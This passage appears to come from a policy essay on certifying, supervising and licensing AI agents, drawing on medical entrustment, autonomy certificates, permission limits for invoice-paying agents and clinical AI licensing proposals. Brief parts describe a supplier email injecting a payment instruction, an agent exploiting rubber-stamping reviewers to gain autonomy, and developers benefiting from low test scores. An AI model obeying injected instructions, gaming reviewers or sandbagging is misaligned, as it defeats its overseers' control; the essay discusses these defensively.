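Proposals for certifying agents don't always cover competence. Zhang and Xu propose that a digital platform should have to admit an agent to a user's account if the agent meets conditions such as having the user's authorisation, acting within speed limits and keeping records that others can audit. An agent could meet all these conditions and still make mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

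Some actions may need to stay with people whatever the evidence. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four tiers for clinical AI tasks. The lowest, tier 0, contains tasks that physicians should not delegate, including high-stakes judgements whose results are hard to verify and actions that could cause irreversible harm.

### Entrustment in medical training

Medical training has the closest human precedent for granting permissions one task at a time. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of work, such as managing patients with cataract, that supervisors can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) distinguishes EPAs, which describe work, from competencies, which describe the person doing it, and recommends a matrix linking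 the two, much like a job analyst's matrix of tasks and abilities.

Supervision has five main levels. A trainee first observes, then works with a supervisor in the room, then with one quickly available, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others. Trainees progress through these levels separately for each activity. In ten Cate and Taylor's example, one trainee is ready to supervise others on one activity while still needing a supervisor in the room for another.

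Supervisors judge whether trainees are ready for more independence by watching them work, talking to them, asking their colleagues and reviewing their results. At the medical school in Utrecht, students usually need two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions before they can do a small activity with indirect supervision. In the discussions, supervisors ask about risks and what the student would do in an unusual case. An accounts manager could test an AI agent in a similar way by giving it an invoice that its instructions don't cover and seeing whether it stops.

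Ten Cate and Taylor want experts to make the final decision, using the number of assessments only as a guideline. They cite research on colonoscopy, where the usual rule required 140 supervised procedures, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study reached a 90% success rate. They also want each description to state what could go wrong and when the permission expires if the trainee doesn't practise.

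### How reliable supervisors' judgements are

A single rating of a trainee is a poor basis for a decision. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat trainees in Taiwan. Differences between trainees accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Another 10.8% came from some raters being stricter than others, and 10.4% from how particular raters judged particular trainees. The largest share, 40.1%, had no identified source and probably reflects differences between cases, variation in the trainee's own performance, and measurement error.

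Averaging many ratings helps. Chen and colleagues used a dependability index that runs from 0 to 1, and estimated how it would change with the number of ratings and raters:

| Ratings | Raters | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.87 |

These estimates also assume that the ratings cover several activities and workplaces. They apply to a trainee's overall readiness, so 30 ratings would not be enough to judge readiness for each activity separately.

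Results from other programmes vary. *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities* reports a dependability of 0.785 for paediatric trainees in China. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, a small study of respiratory nurses, found that differences between nurses accounted for only 18% of the variation.

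Supervisors seem to be better at identifying the strongest and weakest performers than those in between. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* found that the highest and lowest levels of entrustment usually matched ratings of students' skills, but the middle levels didn't match them well. About 70% of the decisions were at two of the middle levels, where a supervisor double-checks either all of a student's findings or only the key ones. A manager choosing between checking all of an agent's payments and checking only the large ones faces a similar decision.

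There is also some doubt about whether supervisors' ratings predict results. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors, using milestone ratings, which are supervisors' judgements of competencies and not entrustment decisions. Patients of highly rated doctors did no better than patients of low-rated doctors, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. The 7-day death rate was 8.0% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. Studies of surgeons' milestone ratings have had mixed results. These doubts are a reason to base an agent's permissions on counted errors wherever possible.

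Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) apply entrustment to AI in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, but they argue that an AI system, unlike a trainee, neither learns from a supervisor's corrections nor is morally accountable for the results. They add that it may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. Some agents can store corrections and consult them later, but an update can still change how they use those corrections.

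### Autonomy levels and certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. The table applies them to paying invoices.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk does the work and asks the agent to look up an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over at any time |
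| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks the clerk how to treat unusual cases |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the invoices; the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. They propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

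A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew it, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

The certificate limits an agent's autonomy but doesn't certify its skill. An agent with a level 4 certificate should ask before it makes an important payment, but the payment it proposes could still be wrong. A single certificate for the whole agent also can't set different limits for different tasks, which an accounts department would need if it wanted the agent to draft payments alone but ask before releasing them.

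Feng and colleagues propose a test that does involve performance. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then gradually increase the user's involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. An agent that needed only the user's approvals to succeed would count as level 4, and one that needed advice would count as level 3. The result depends on the chosen success rate, so evaluators would still need a pass mark for the task.

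In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that certificates could also list an agent's tools and capabilities. They warn that such claims may become outdated, and that certifying something nobody can verify would create a false sense of security. They give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the websites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't.

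### A rule for promotion and demotion

Levels don't specify when an agent should move between them. *The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja (2026) of the small firm Pheo Inc, proposes a rule for this, which applies to one skill at a time.

An agent starts by observing. Once authorised by a person, it moves to a sandbox, where a person reviews every draft it produces. At the next tier, its drafts take effect once a person approves them. At the highest tier, it acts alone, and people step in only when there is a problem.

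Promotion after the sandbox depends on the correction rate ρ, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a batch. If *t* is the current batch and τ is the highest acceptable correction rate, the agent qualifies when:

ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃ and ρₜ ≤ τ and a person authorises the promotion

If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. Demotion happens automatically, without authorisation, when the correction rate passes a separate limit or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the higher tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again.

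Suppose τ is 5% and reviewers correct 12, 9, 7 and 4 drafts in four batches of 100. After the fourth batch, the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier and is below 5%, so a manager may promote the agent.

The rule is clear enough to program, but Weber and Taneja give no numbers for the batch size or the thresholds. A batch of 100 with no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. That may be enough for drafting payments, but the payment example in the previous section required a rate of 0.08%.

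Requiring an agent's correction rate to fall would also exclude any agent that needs no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall below zero. And an agent whose true rate stays at 5% has about a 44% chance of appearing to improve between two batches of 100. Requiring a low rate over several batches would probably work better.

Weber and Taneja tested whether their system improves a language model's answers, but not whether its promotion rule promotes the right agents. They gave the model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Structured guidance based on a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. These results are some evidence that the system can improve answers, but Weber and Taneja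 report no confidence intervals or significance tests.

### When reviewers stop checking carefully

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean only that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If reviewers correct only real mistakes, the correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Suppose an agent consistently makes mistakes in 10% of its drafts. Reviewers who catch 90% of them will correct 9% of the drafts, but if they grow bored and catch only 30%, they will correct 3%. The agent hasn't improved, but its correction rate is now falling and low, so it qualifies for promotion.

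The problem may get worse as agents improve. A clerk who approves 500 drafts and finds nothing wrong has little reason to read the next one closely. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent this rubber-stamping at level 4, and warn that an agent with its own aims could exploit it to gain more autonomy. Flagging more cases for review isn't always a solution. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) points out that false alarms can overload reviewers, and suggests that a stronger model should filter doubtful cases before any reach a person.

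Weber and Taneja recommend "seeded checks", in which the organisation plants known mistakes among the drafts. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted mistakes, their catch rate is about 30%, so a correction rate of 3% implies an error rate of about 3 / 0.30 = 10%. With only 50 planted mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 16%. The estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

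Once the agent acts alone, the correction rate becomes even less useful. Nobody reviews most of the agent's work, so the rate could fall to almost zero on the day the agent is promoted. The firm therefore has to keep checking a random sample of payments for automatic demotion to work.

### Turning a permission into limits

A permission such as "the agent may pay suppliers" is too vague for software to enforce. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should check permission each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of relying on broad access granted at the start. The check must also cover the action's details. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money to a recipient. If a rule allows the agent to use the tool but doesn't restrict the recipient, the agent can send money to anyone.

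The table shows how a firm might limit an agent that pays invoices. The amounts are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Can make payments but can't edit supplier records | Stops it from changing bank details and then paying the new account |
| Data | Can read invoices, orders and the list of approved suppliers | Keeps payroll and other private records out of reach |
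| Amount | $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per day | Limits the loss from a single mistake or a repeated one |
| Time | Office hours only; access expires after 30 days | Makes it likelier that somebody notices a problem, and removes forgotten access |
| Approval | A person approves larger payments and any payment to a new account | Adds a check where errors or fraud would cost most |
| Log | Every attempt, including refused ones, with the model version and any approver | Lets the firm investigate errors and spot changes |

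The daily limit is necessary because many small payments can add up. With only the $2,000 per-payment limit, an agent that repeated a mistake 100 times could lose $200,000. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of separate actions as one of the main gaps in current systems.

Tighter limits can also reduce the testing needed. In the earlier payment example, a wrong payment cost $5,000 and a review cost $4, so the firm needed 3,750 error-free trials. If the $2,000 limit also caps the loss from each mistake at $2,000, the acceptable error rate rises to 4 / 2,000 = 0.2%, and about 1,500 error-free trials are enough.

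Software outside the model should enforce the limits, because the model may be misled. A supplier's email could contain an instruction to pay a new account immediately. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way around authorisation, since the sender uses authority that the firm gave only to the agent. If the payment software allows payments only to approved accounts, it will block this one even if the agent attempts it.

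*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes writing the rules as an unsolved problem. In *ToolFence*, a language model writes them from the user's request and from reviewed descriptions of the tools, and it is not given any emails or documents that could contain hidden instructions. Job analysis may also help, because the annotated task list described earlier already contains much of what the rules have to cover.

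### Why permission should not carry over

Suppose the agent has earned permission to pay invoices, and the manager now wants it to pay employees' expense claims. Both tasks involve reading a document, checking an amount and sending money. But an expense claim usually has no purchase order to compare it with, and the agent may have to decide whether a dinner was a business expense. Its record on invoices is weak evidence of how often it will get that decision wrong.

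Doctors face similar limits. Ten Cate and Taylor describe a trainee who can manage complex births unsupervised in a general hospital but may need supervision again after moving to a specialist hospital, where the activity has the same name but the cases are more difficult.

Chen and colleagues' data are weak evidence for extending an agent's permissions more generously from one activity to others. Only 2.0% of the variation in ratings came from particular trainees being better or worse at particular activities, which suggests that a trainee who is ready for one activity is often ready for others. But raters may also have let a general impression of each trainee influence all their ratings. Even if the pattern is real, it may not hold for agents, whose strengths can be much more uneven than those of trainees who share a medical education and work in one specialty.

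Evidence from a similar task can still save some time. The manager might let the agent start by drafting expense claims instead of only observing, and focus the new tests on what differs, such as missing receipts and personal spending. The agent should also get separate access for the new task so the firm can withdraw one permission without affecting the other.

### When to test again

A new model version should trigger the fullest re-test, because it can change how the agent handles every case. Patil and colleagues recommend recording the model, settings and prompts in use, which makes changes easier to trace. If the developer allows it, the firm can keep the old version working while the new one drafts payments for the same invoices. Staff can then compare the two versions' results before switching.

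New tools and prompts can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues note that a tool for changing a database creates new situations in which an agent may need approval. An added instruction to "pay promptly to earn discounts" could make an agent less willing to stop at a doubtful invoice. Updates to existing tools can matter too. In tests described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error message. For a small change, the firm could rerun a fixed set of past cases and add some that involve the change.

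The task may change while the agent stays the same. The firm might start buying from abroad, adopt new approval rules or become the target of a new kind of fraud. Staff who know the work are more likely to notice these changes than the people who maintain the software, so they need a way to request a re-test.

Rising errors are a reason to re-test an agent even if nobody knows of any change. Suppose an agent normally makes mistakes on 2% of its drafts, and the firm checks 200 drafts a week. The firm should expect about four mistakes a week and would find nine or more by chance in about 2% of weeks, so re-testing at nine mistakes would cause roughly one false alarm a year. This method is too slow for payments that the agent releases itself. At an error rate of 0.08% and 200 invoices a month, the firm would expect one error about every six months, so it should investigate every wrong payment.

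Setting an expiry date on permissions can help catch changes that nobody noticed. Doctors' permissions may need one because skills fade without practice. An agent's skills don't fade this way, but its tools and the work around it can change gradually.

While a re-test is under way, the agent can usually go back to drafting payments for a person to approve. If the alarm turns out to be false, a month of reviews will have cost $800 (200 invoices at $4 per review), much less than the $5,000 that one wrong payment cost in the earlier example. The firm should therefore be quicker to withdraw a permission than to grant one, and it needs enough staff to take over the checking at short notice.

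## How licensing a person differs from gating a model

Governments license some occupations, which makes it illegal to do certain work without a licence. As Bressman (2026) describes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, medical licensing emerged in the United States in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a confusing market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910 then exposed large differences between medical schools and prompted common standards for training. Several proposals would now extend licensing to AI.

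### From practice analysis to discipline

Licensing starts with a practice analysis, which is a job analysis of a whole profession. A panel of practitioners lists the tasks, and a much larger group rates how often they do each one and how much it matters. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing runs such a survey about every three years for the US nursing examination. The survey focuses on newly licensed nurses, because the licence has to cover what a beginner does.

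Examiners use the ratings to write a blueprint, which sets the share of questions for each area of work. The table shows a simple version in which examiners multiply frequency by importance. The ratings in it are invented and run from 1 to 5.

| Area | Frequency | Importance | Product | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine medicines | 5 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| Infection control | 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
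| Severe allergic reactions | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

A candidate could get every question on allergic reactions wrong and still score 90. Expert panels can adjust the weights to prevent this, but no exam has room for many questions on every rare emergency.

Candidates also need an education and supervised practice. A US doctor finishes medical school, passes a three-step national examination and spends at least a year, usually several, treating patients under supervision as a resident.

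The licence gives its holder a scope of practice, the set of acts that the person may lawfully perform. A doctor's scope is so broad that a dermatologist may legally deliver a baby, though few hospitals would allow it. Hospitals grant narrower privileges for particular procedures, and insurers and specialty boards add their own limits. Nurse practitioners have a narrower legal scope than doctors, and some states require them to have an agreement with a supervising doctor.

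Doctors renew their licences every few years, mostly by completing continuing education. If someone complains, the state medical board can investigate and then fine the doctor, require retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence.

### What the examination leaves to other stages

A written examination tests knowledge and reasoning about cases that somebody has already described. Until 2020, the US medical licensing exam also had a part in which candidates examined actors playing patients. The exam's organisers suspended this part during the pandemic and abolished it in January 2021. Medical schools and residency programmes now have to judge whether a candidate can take a history or examine a patient.

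| What a doctor needs | Where the system mainly checks it |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge and reasoning about written cases | Examination |
| Talking to patients and examining them | Medical school and residency |
| Performing procedures | Residency and hospital privileges |
| Knowing when to ask for help | Residency |
| Keeping up to date | Renewal |
| Honesty and fitness to practise | Background checks and discipline |

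An AI model that passes the examination has met only the requirement in the first row. That requirement matters, since Gray and colleagues found lower death rates among patients of hospital doctors with high certification scores. But those doctors had also completed all the other stages.

Even the full licensing process leaves a lot unmeasured. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, point out that hardly anyone measures how accurately a licensed doctor makes a particular diagnosis outside research studies and malpractice investigations. They cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 30% to 40% of cases of diabetic eye disease, judged against a very strict standard. A licensed person has therefore met the profession's entry requirements but may still have a high error rate on a specific task.

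### Whether licensing raises quality as well as prices

Licensing limits competition, which can raise prices, so economists have studied whether customers get better work in return. *Occupational Licensing*, a 2015 White House report, reviewed research on stricter licensing rules and found higher prices in 9 of 11 studies but better quality in only 2 of 12. Quality is harder to measure than price, which may explain part of the gap.

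Scope-of-practice rules can also raise prices. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states that let nurse practitioners work independently with states that restricted them. The restrictions raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Infant deaths are a crude measure of check-up quality, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

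Licensing has had clearer benefits where bad work was common and dangerous. US states began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses these differences to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80% of the increase in prices. Even so, they estimate that licensing reduced the total benefit workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12%. These estimates cover only occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes medicine.

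Clinical AI resembles early midwifery in that mistakes can be deadly and patients can't easily judge quality. But licensing it would probably have different drawbacks. Licensing people reduces the number of workers, while one licensed model could serve any number of patients. Expensive tests would instead reduce the number of developers, and the largest companies could afford them most easily.

Existing professions might also use licensing to keep AI out. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". Research on licensing gives some support to this concern, but it doesn't show that an unlicensed AI model would be safe.

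### Comparing a licence holder with a model

#### Versions and copies

A licence applies to the same person throughout a career, but a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A licence attached to the name could soon cover a model that nobody tested.

Doctors change too, because they forget things, fall ill and pick up bad habits. If a developer freezes a model, its internal parameters stay exactly the same, which makes it more constant than any person. The difference between licensing a doctor and gating a model therefore depends on whether the licence names a specific version of the model and whether the hospital can keep using that version. Many hospitals will rely on models that another company controls and can update. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),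 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked how device manufacturers could detect such updates and respond to them, for example through contracts or technical controls.

The speed of change is harder to deal with. Human professions change slowly enough for a survey every three years to be useful, but an AI model can be replaced within months. Suppose a model needs a six-month supervised trial before it gets a two-year licence, and its developer releases a new version every four months. A newer version would be available before the trial ended, and six more would appear before the licence expired. A hospital would have to choose between an outdated licensed model and a newer, possibly better one without a licence.

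*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) notes that aviation separates a pilot's certificate from type ratings for particular types of aircraft, and suggests narrower credentials for specific ways of working with AI. An agent could similarly have a general certificate and a separate rating for each set of tools. The precedent is only partial, because a pilot who changes aircraft is still the same pilot, while a new model version is more like a new pilot in the same aircraft.

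Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 doctors each give a drug to 100 patients a year, and each doctor has a 1% chance of being wrong about the safe dose. If their errors are independent, about ten doctors will be wrong and about 1,000 patients will be at risk. If all 1,000 clinics instead use one model with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that no patient is at risk and a 1% chance that all 100,000 are. The expected number of patients at risk is 1,000 in both cases, but an error in the shared model would put 100 times that many at risk.

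Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent, because doctors read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. When copies of a model share a mistake, the developer can correct them all at once, whereas disciplining one doctor doesn't correct the others. But suspending the model would remove it from every clinic that uses it on the same day, so a regulator might hesitate to do that even with good reason.

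#### Sanctions and liability

The risk of losing a licence gives a doctor a personal reason to be careful. A model has no income or career to lose. Warning a model in its instructions that it could lose its licence might change its answers, but only testing would show whether the answers became safer.

Sanctions also protect patients by removing dangerous practitioners, and that function does work for software. They can also influence the company that makes the model. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts a doctor, whom a board can question and discipline, with a company that can be fined while its software makes the decisions. A fine may persuade the company to test more before release, but it gives nobody a reason to take extra care with a particular patient. A company with millions of cases may also treat occasional fines as a cost of doing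 business.

Liability is also less clear when an AI model contributes to an injury. A patient can usually sue a negligent doctor, and often the hospital too. With a model, the company that built it, another that adapted it, the hospital and a supervising doctor may all blame one another. In October 2026, the American Medical Association proposed dividing responsibility based on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent the harm, Nonalgorithmic reports.

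Lovén suggests dividing liability differently, through a credential whose holder would be strictly liable for any AI output they signed, even without negligence. In the European Union, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, liability doesn't directly increase or decrease with a system's declared level of autonomy. Legislatures can change who pays more easily than they can give a model something to lose.

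#### Work that the examination didn't cover

A licensing examination tests a small part of a profession's work, and the licensing body assumes that a candidate who does well on it can do most of the rest. This is reasonable for people because candidates have had similar training and share basic abilities that employers take for granted. Lovén argues that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as evidence of competence, and that AI weakens this evidence by making such work easy to produce. A high examination score may therefore support fewer conclusions about a model than about a person.

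### Examination scores and realistic practice

General-purpose models had already done very well on medical licensing questions and on practice questions for eye specialists. Hunt and colleagues tested four such models on a real diagnostic task, detecting diabetic eye disease that was more than mild in photographs of the retina. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with about 0.94 for retina specialists on the same images.

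The researchers then adjusted GPT-4o's threshold to miss fewer patients. The model detected 88% of the cases but correctly cleared only 63% of the people without the disease. If 200 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, it would miss 24 of them and send 296 healthy people for unnecessary examinations.

These results may overstate performance, because the photographs were public and could have been in the training data. Hunt and colleagues also used an easier standard of comparison than the FDA expects for autonomous devices. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Reading photographs is also a different skill from answering text questions, so the study is good evidence that a licensing score doesn't show how well a model does a different kind of work, but weaker evidence about work that resembles the examination.

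In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied a task closer to the examination. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult a language model, while the others used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the other group.

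Much of the gap came from the conversations, in which participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always take up a correct suggestion. A written examination supplies all the relevant facts, so it can't show whether a model will ask for a missing one. The models are old by now, and the participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, but the study still shows that a hospital has to test a model together with the people who will use it.

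Bressman goes further, arguing that passing a board-style examination is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests of the ways models fail, including made-up facts, excessive agreement with the user and unpredictable changes between answers. Alon Bergman, a health economist who supports a similar licensing system, is less dismissive. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he says recent trials show a large overlap between the core thinking in primary care and what AI does well. Both could be right, since a model may reason well about most patients and still fail in ways that doctors' exams don't test.

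### Gates that open and gates that close

A human licence is a competence gate, a rule that grants more permission when someone shows more ability. Rules for powerful AI models are instead often hazard gates, which restrict a model or who may use it because the model has shown a dangerous ability.

The same cybersecurity score could be used to grant an agent permissions and to restrict who may use its underlying model. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 programs with hidden security flaws and counts how many it can find and exploit. A firm lets agents that score at least 70 look for flaws in its payment system. The model's developer considers a score of 80 or more dangerous and lets only approved security organisations use a model that reaches it.

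| Score | The firm's competence gate | The developer's hazard gate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Closed: the agent would miss too many flaws | Open: anyone may use the model |
| 75 | Open: the agent may test the payment system | Open: anyone may use the model |
| 85 | Open: the agent may test the payment system | Closed: only approved organisations may use the model |

With a score of 85, the agent is better at the job than it was at 75, but the firm can no longer use it unless the developer approves the firm. The two rules are compatible because the firm is checking whether the agent can do the job, while the developer is considering what a stranger could do with it. Finding a flaw to fix takes largely the same skills as finding one to attack, so a better test of the agent wouldn't separate the two uses. Checking who the user is might separate them, and developers already restrict some frontier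 models this way.

Licensing boards rarely have to weigh a person's skill against the harm it could do. A locksmith knows how to break into houses, but no board rejects candidates for being too skilled. It may check their criminal records instead, and a dishonest locksmith can rob only one house at a time. A model has no criminal record to check, and thousands of strangers can use copies of it at once.

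The gates also need different evidence, because a competence gate depends on how reliably the agent succeeds and a hazard gate depends on whether it can succeed at all. Suppose an agent succeeds at a particular attack in 10% of attempts. No firm would rely on it, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Reporting only the average success rate would make this agent look harmless.

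Uncertainty also affects the two gates differently. An agent that scores 75 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66 to 83. A cautious firm would use the lower figure, which is below its threshold of 70, while a cautious developer would use the upper figure, which is above its threshold of 80. Both would then block an agent that passes both gates in the table, and only a longer test could show whether blocking it was necessary.

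Developers' incentives also differ at each gate. A high score helps a developer sell an agent for skilled work, so evaluators should check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. When a low score would help the developer avoid restrictions, evaluators should check whether it gave the model enough time, suitable tools and clear instructions. Examiners who license people are used to candidates who cheat to pass, but they have little experience with candidates who benefit from failing.

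### The proposal to license clinical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (November 2025), health policy researchers Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra set out the most complete plan for applying human licensing to AI. They argue that general-purpose models no longer fit the FDA's rules for medical devices. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as identifying suspicious lumps in lung scans.

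*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises the three main arguments that medical device review suits clinical AI models poorly. Device review assumes that software stays much the same, but developers often update these models. It also assumes that software has a narrow purpose, whereas one model may interpret a scan, suggest a dose and advise the patient. Finally, it assumes that a single manufacturer is in control, although one company may build a model that another adapts and a third extends.

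The proposal follows the stages of a human licence, as a table published by Penn LDI sets out:

1. *Examination.* The developer shows through technical tests that the model has the competencies it needs for its intended work.
2. *Residency.* The model works under supervision in an accredited health system.
3. *Scope of practice.* The licence lists the functions the model may perform, the patients it may serve, its degree of autonomy and the supervision each function needs.
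4. *Local privileges.* Each hospital decides which of the licensed functions to allow, monitors the results and can switch the model off.
5. *Renewal.* The developer repeats updated tests every year and reports how the model has performed with patients.
6. *Discipline.* A digital board handles complaints. It can put a model on probation, order a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public list of disciplined models.

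Ideally, a new federal board would oversee the system. The FDA could continue to assess models before release, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

This plan permits a much narrower range of work than a doctor's license does. Its permissions resemble those that supervisors grant trainees for one activity at a time, which would suit an agent whose abilities are uneven. The plan handles rapid change less well, because an agent could be updated several times between yearly tests.

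Liability would depend on how much autonomy the model had. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions or work done under a restricted licence, while the developer would be liable when the model had more autonomy in lower-risk work. For example, the doctor and the hospital would be liable for a mistake in chemotherapy that the model suggested and the doctor approved, but the developer would be liable if the model made a mistake when renewing a routine prescription alone.

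This gives developers a reason to be careful before they seek autonomy, but it may also encourage them to keep a doctor nominally in charge. A doctor who approves hundreds of suggestions a day could be liable for mistakes that nobody could realistically catch. In Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026), Chevon Rariy, who advises the FDA on digital health, says that expecting tired clinicians to check every output isn't realistic or sustainable.

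### Replies and later support

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue of *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They agree that models can make humanlike errors, such as lapses in judgement, and they like that supervision would vary with the task.

But they think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools, and that some central regulation would still be needed to examine each model's potential for harm before use. They describe liability as unresolved, and they doubt whether the kind of expertise medical boards have with people could be developed for AI. Later, in May 2026, the boards' national federation announced a group to draft recommendations on AI in medical practice, according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New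 Workgroup* (2026).

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel supported licensing AI agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They argue that a shortage of doctors makes such agents urgently necessary, and that tools that only help existing doctors can't fill the gap.

Bergman gives Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. A model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a one- or two-year licence for that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone.

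Requiring the median score is stricter than requiring a pass, but the examination's weaknesses still apply. The supervised period is therefore the more important safeguard, and its value depends on how many cases clinicians review.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office would certify competence nationally, while states would keep control of scope of practice and supervision. A single national standard would prevent 50 different examinations, but a mistake in it would affect every state.

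#### Licensing a function or a provider

Supporters of licensing disagree about what should hold the licence. Nonalgorithmic reports that an October 2026 AMA framework uses the term licensing to mean permission for an AI system to work in a "defined clinical capacity". The framework explicitly excludes a licence to practise medicine. An AMA article on the new policy is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

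The Cicero Institute's bill would instead license a company as a new kind of healthcare provider. According to Nonalgorithmic, the September 2026 version gives a company a provisional two-year licence, which becomes a full one if its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets the provisional licence once it swears that it meets the requirements. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

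The automatic licence reverses the usual burden of proof, because the AI gets its licence if the regulator is slow to decide. A medical graduate has to wait for the board to mark the examination before becoming a doctor. The bill also protects the doctor each company names as medical director, the only person in the arrangement whom a medical board could discipline, from automatic professional liability for the AI's outputs.

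Such bills are a small part of what states have considered. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) found 143 state bills between January 2022 and May 2025 that could affect AI in mental health care. Only 17 gave a role to professional licensing boards, 16 dealt with malpractice or liability, and two dealt with prescribing. The search ended before most of the proposals above appeared.

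### The case for keeping device regulation

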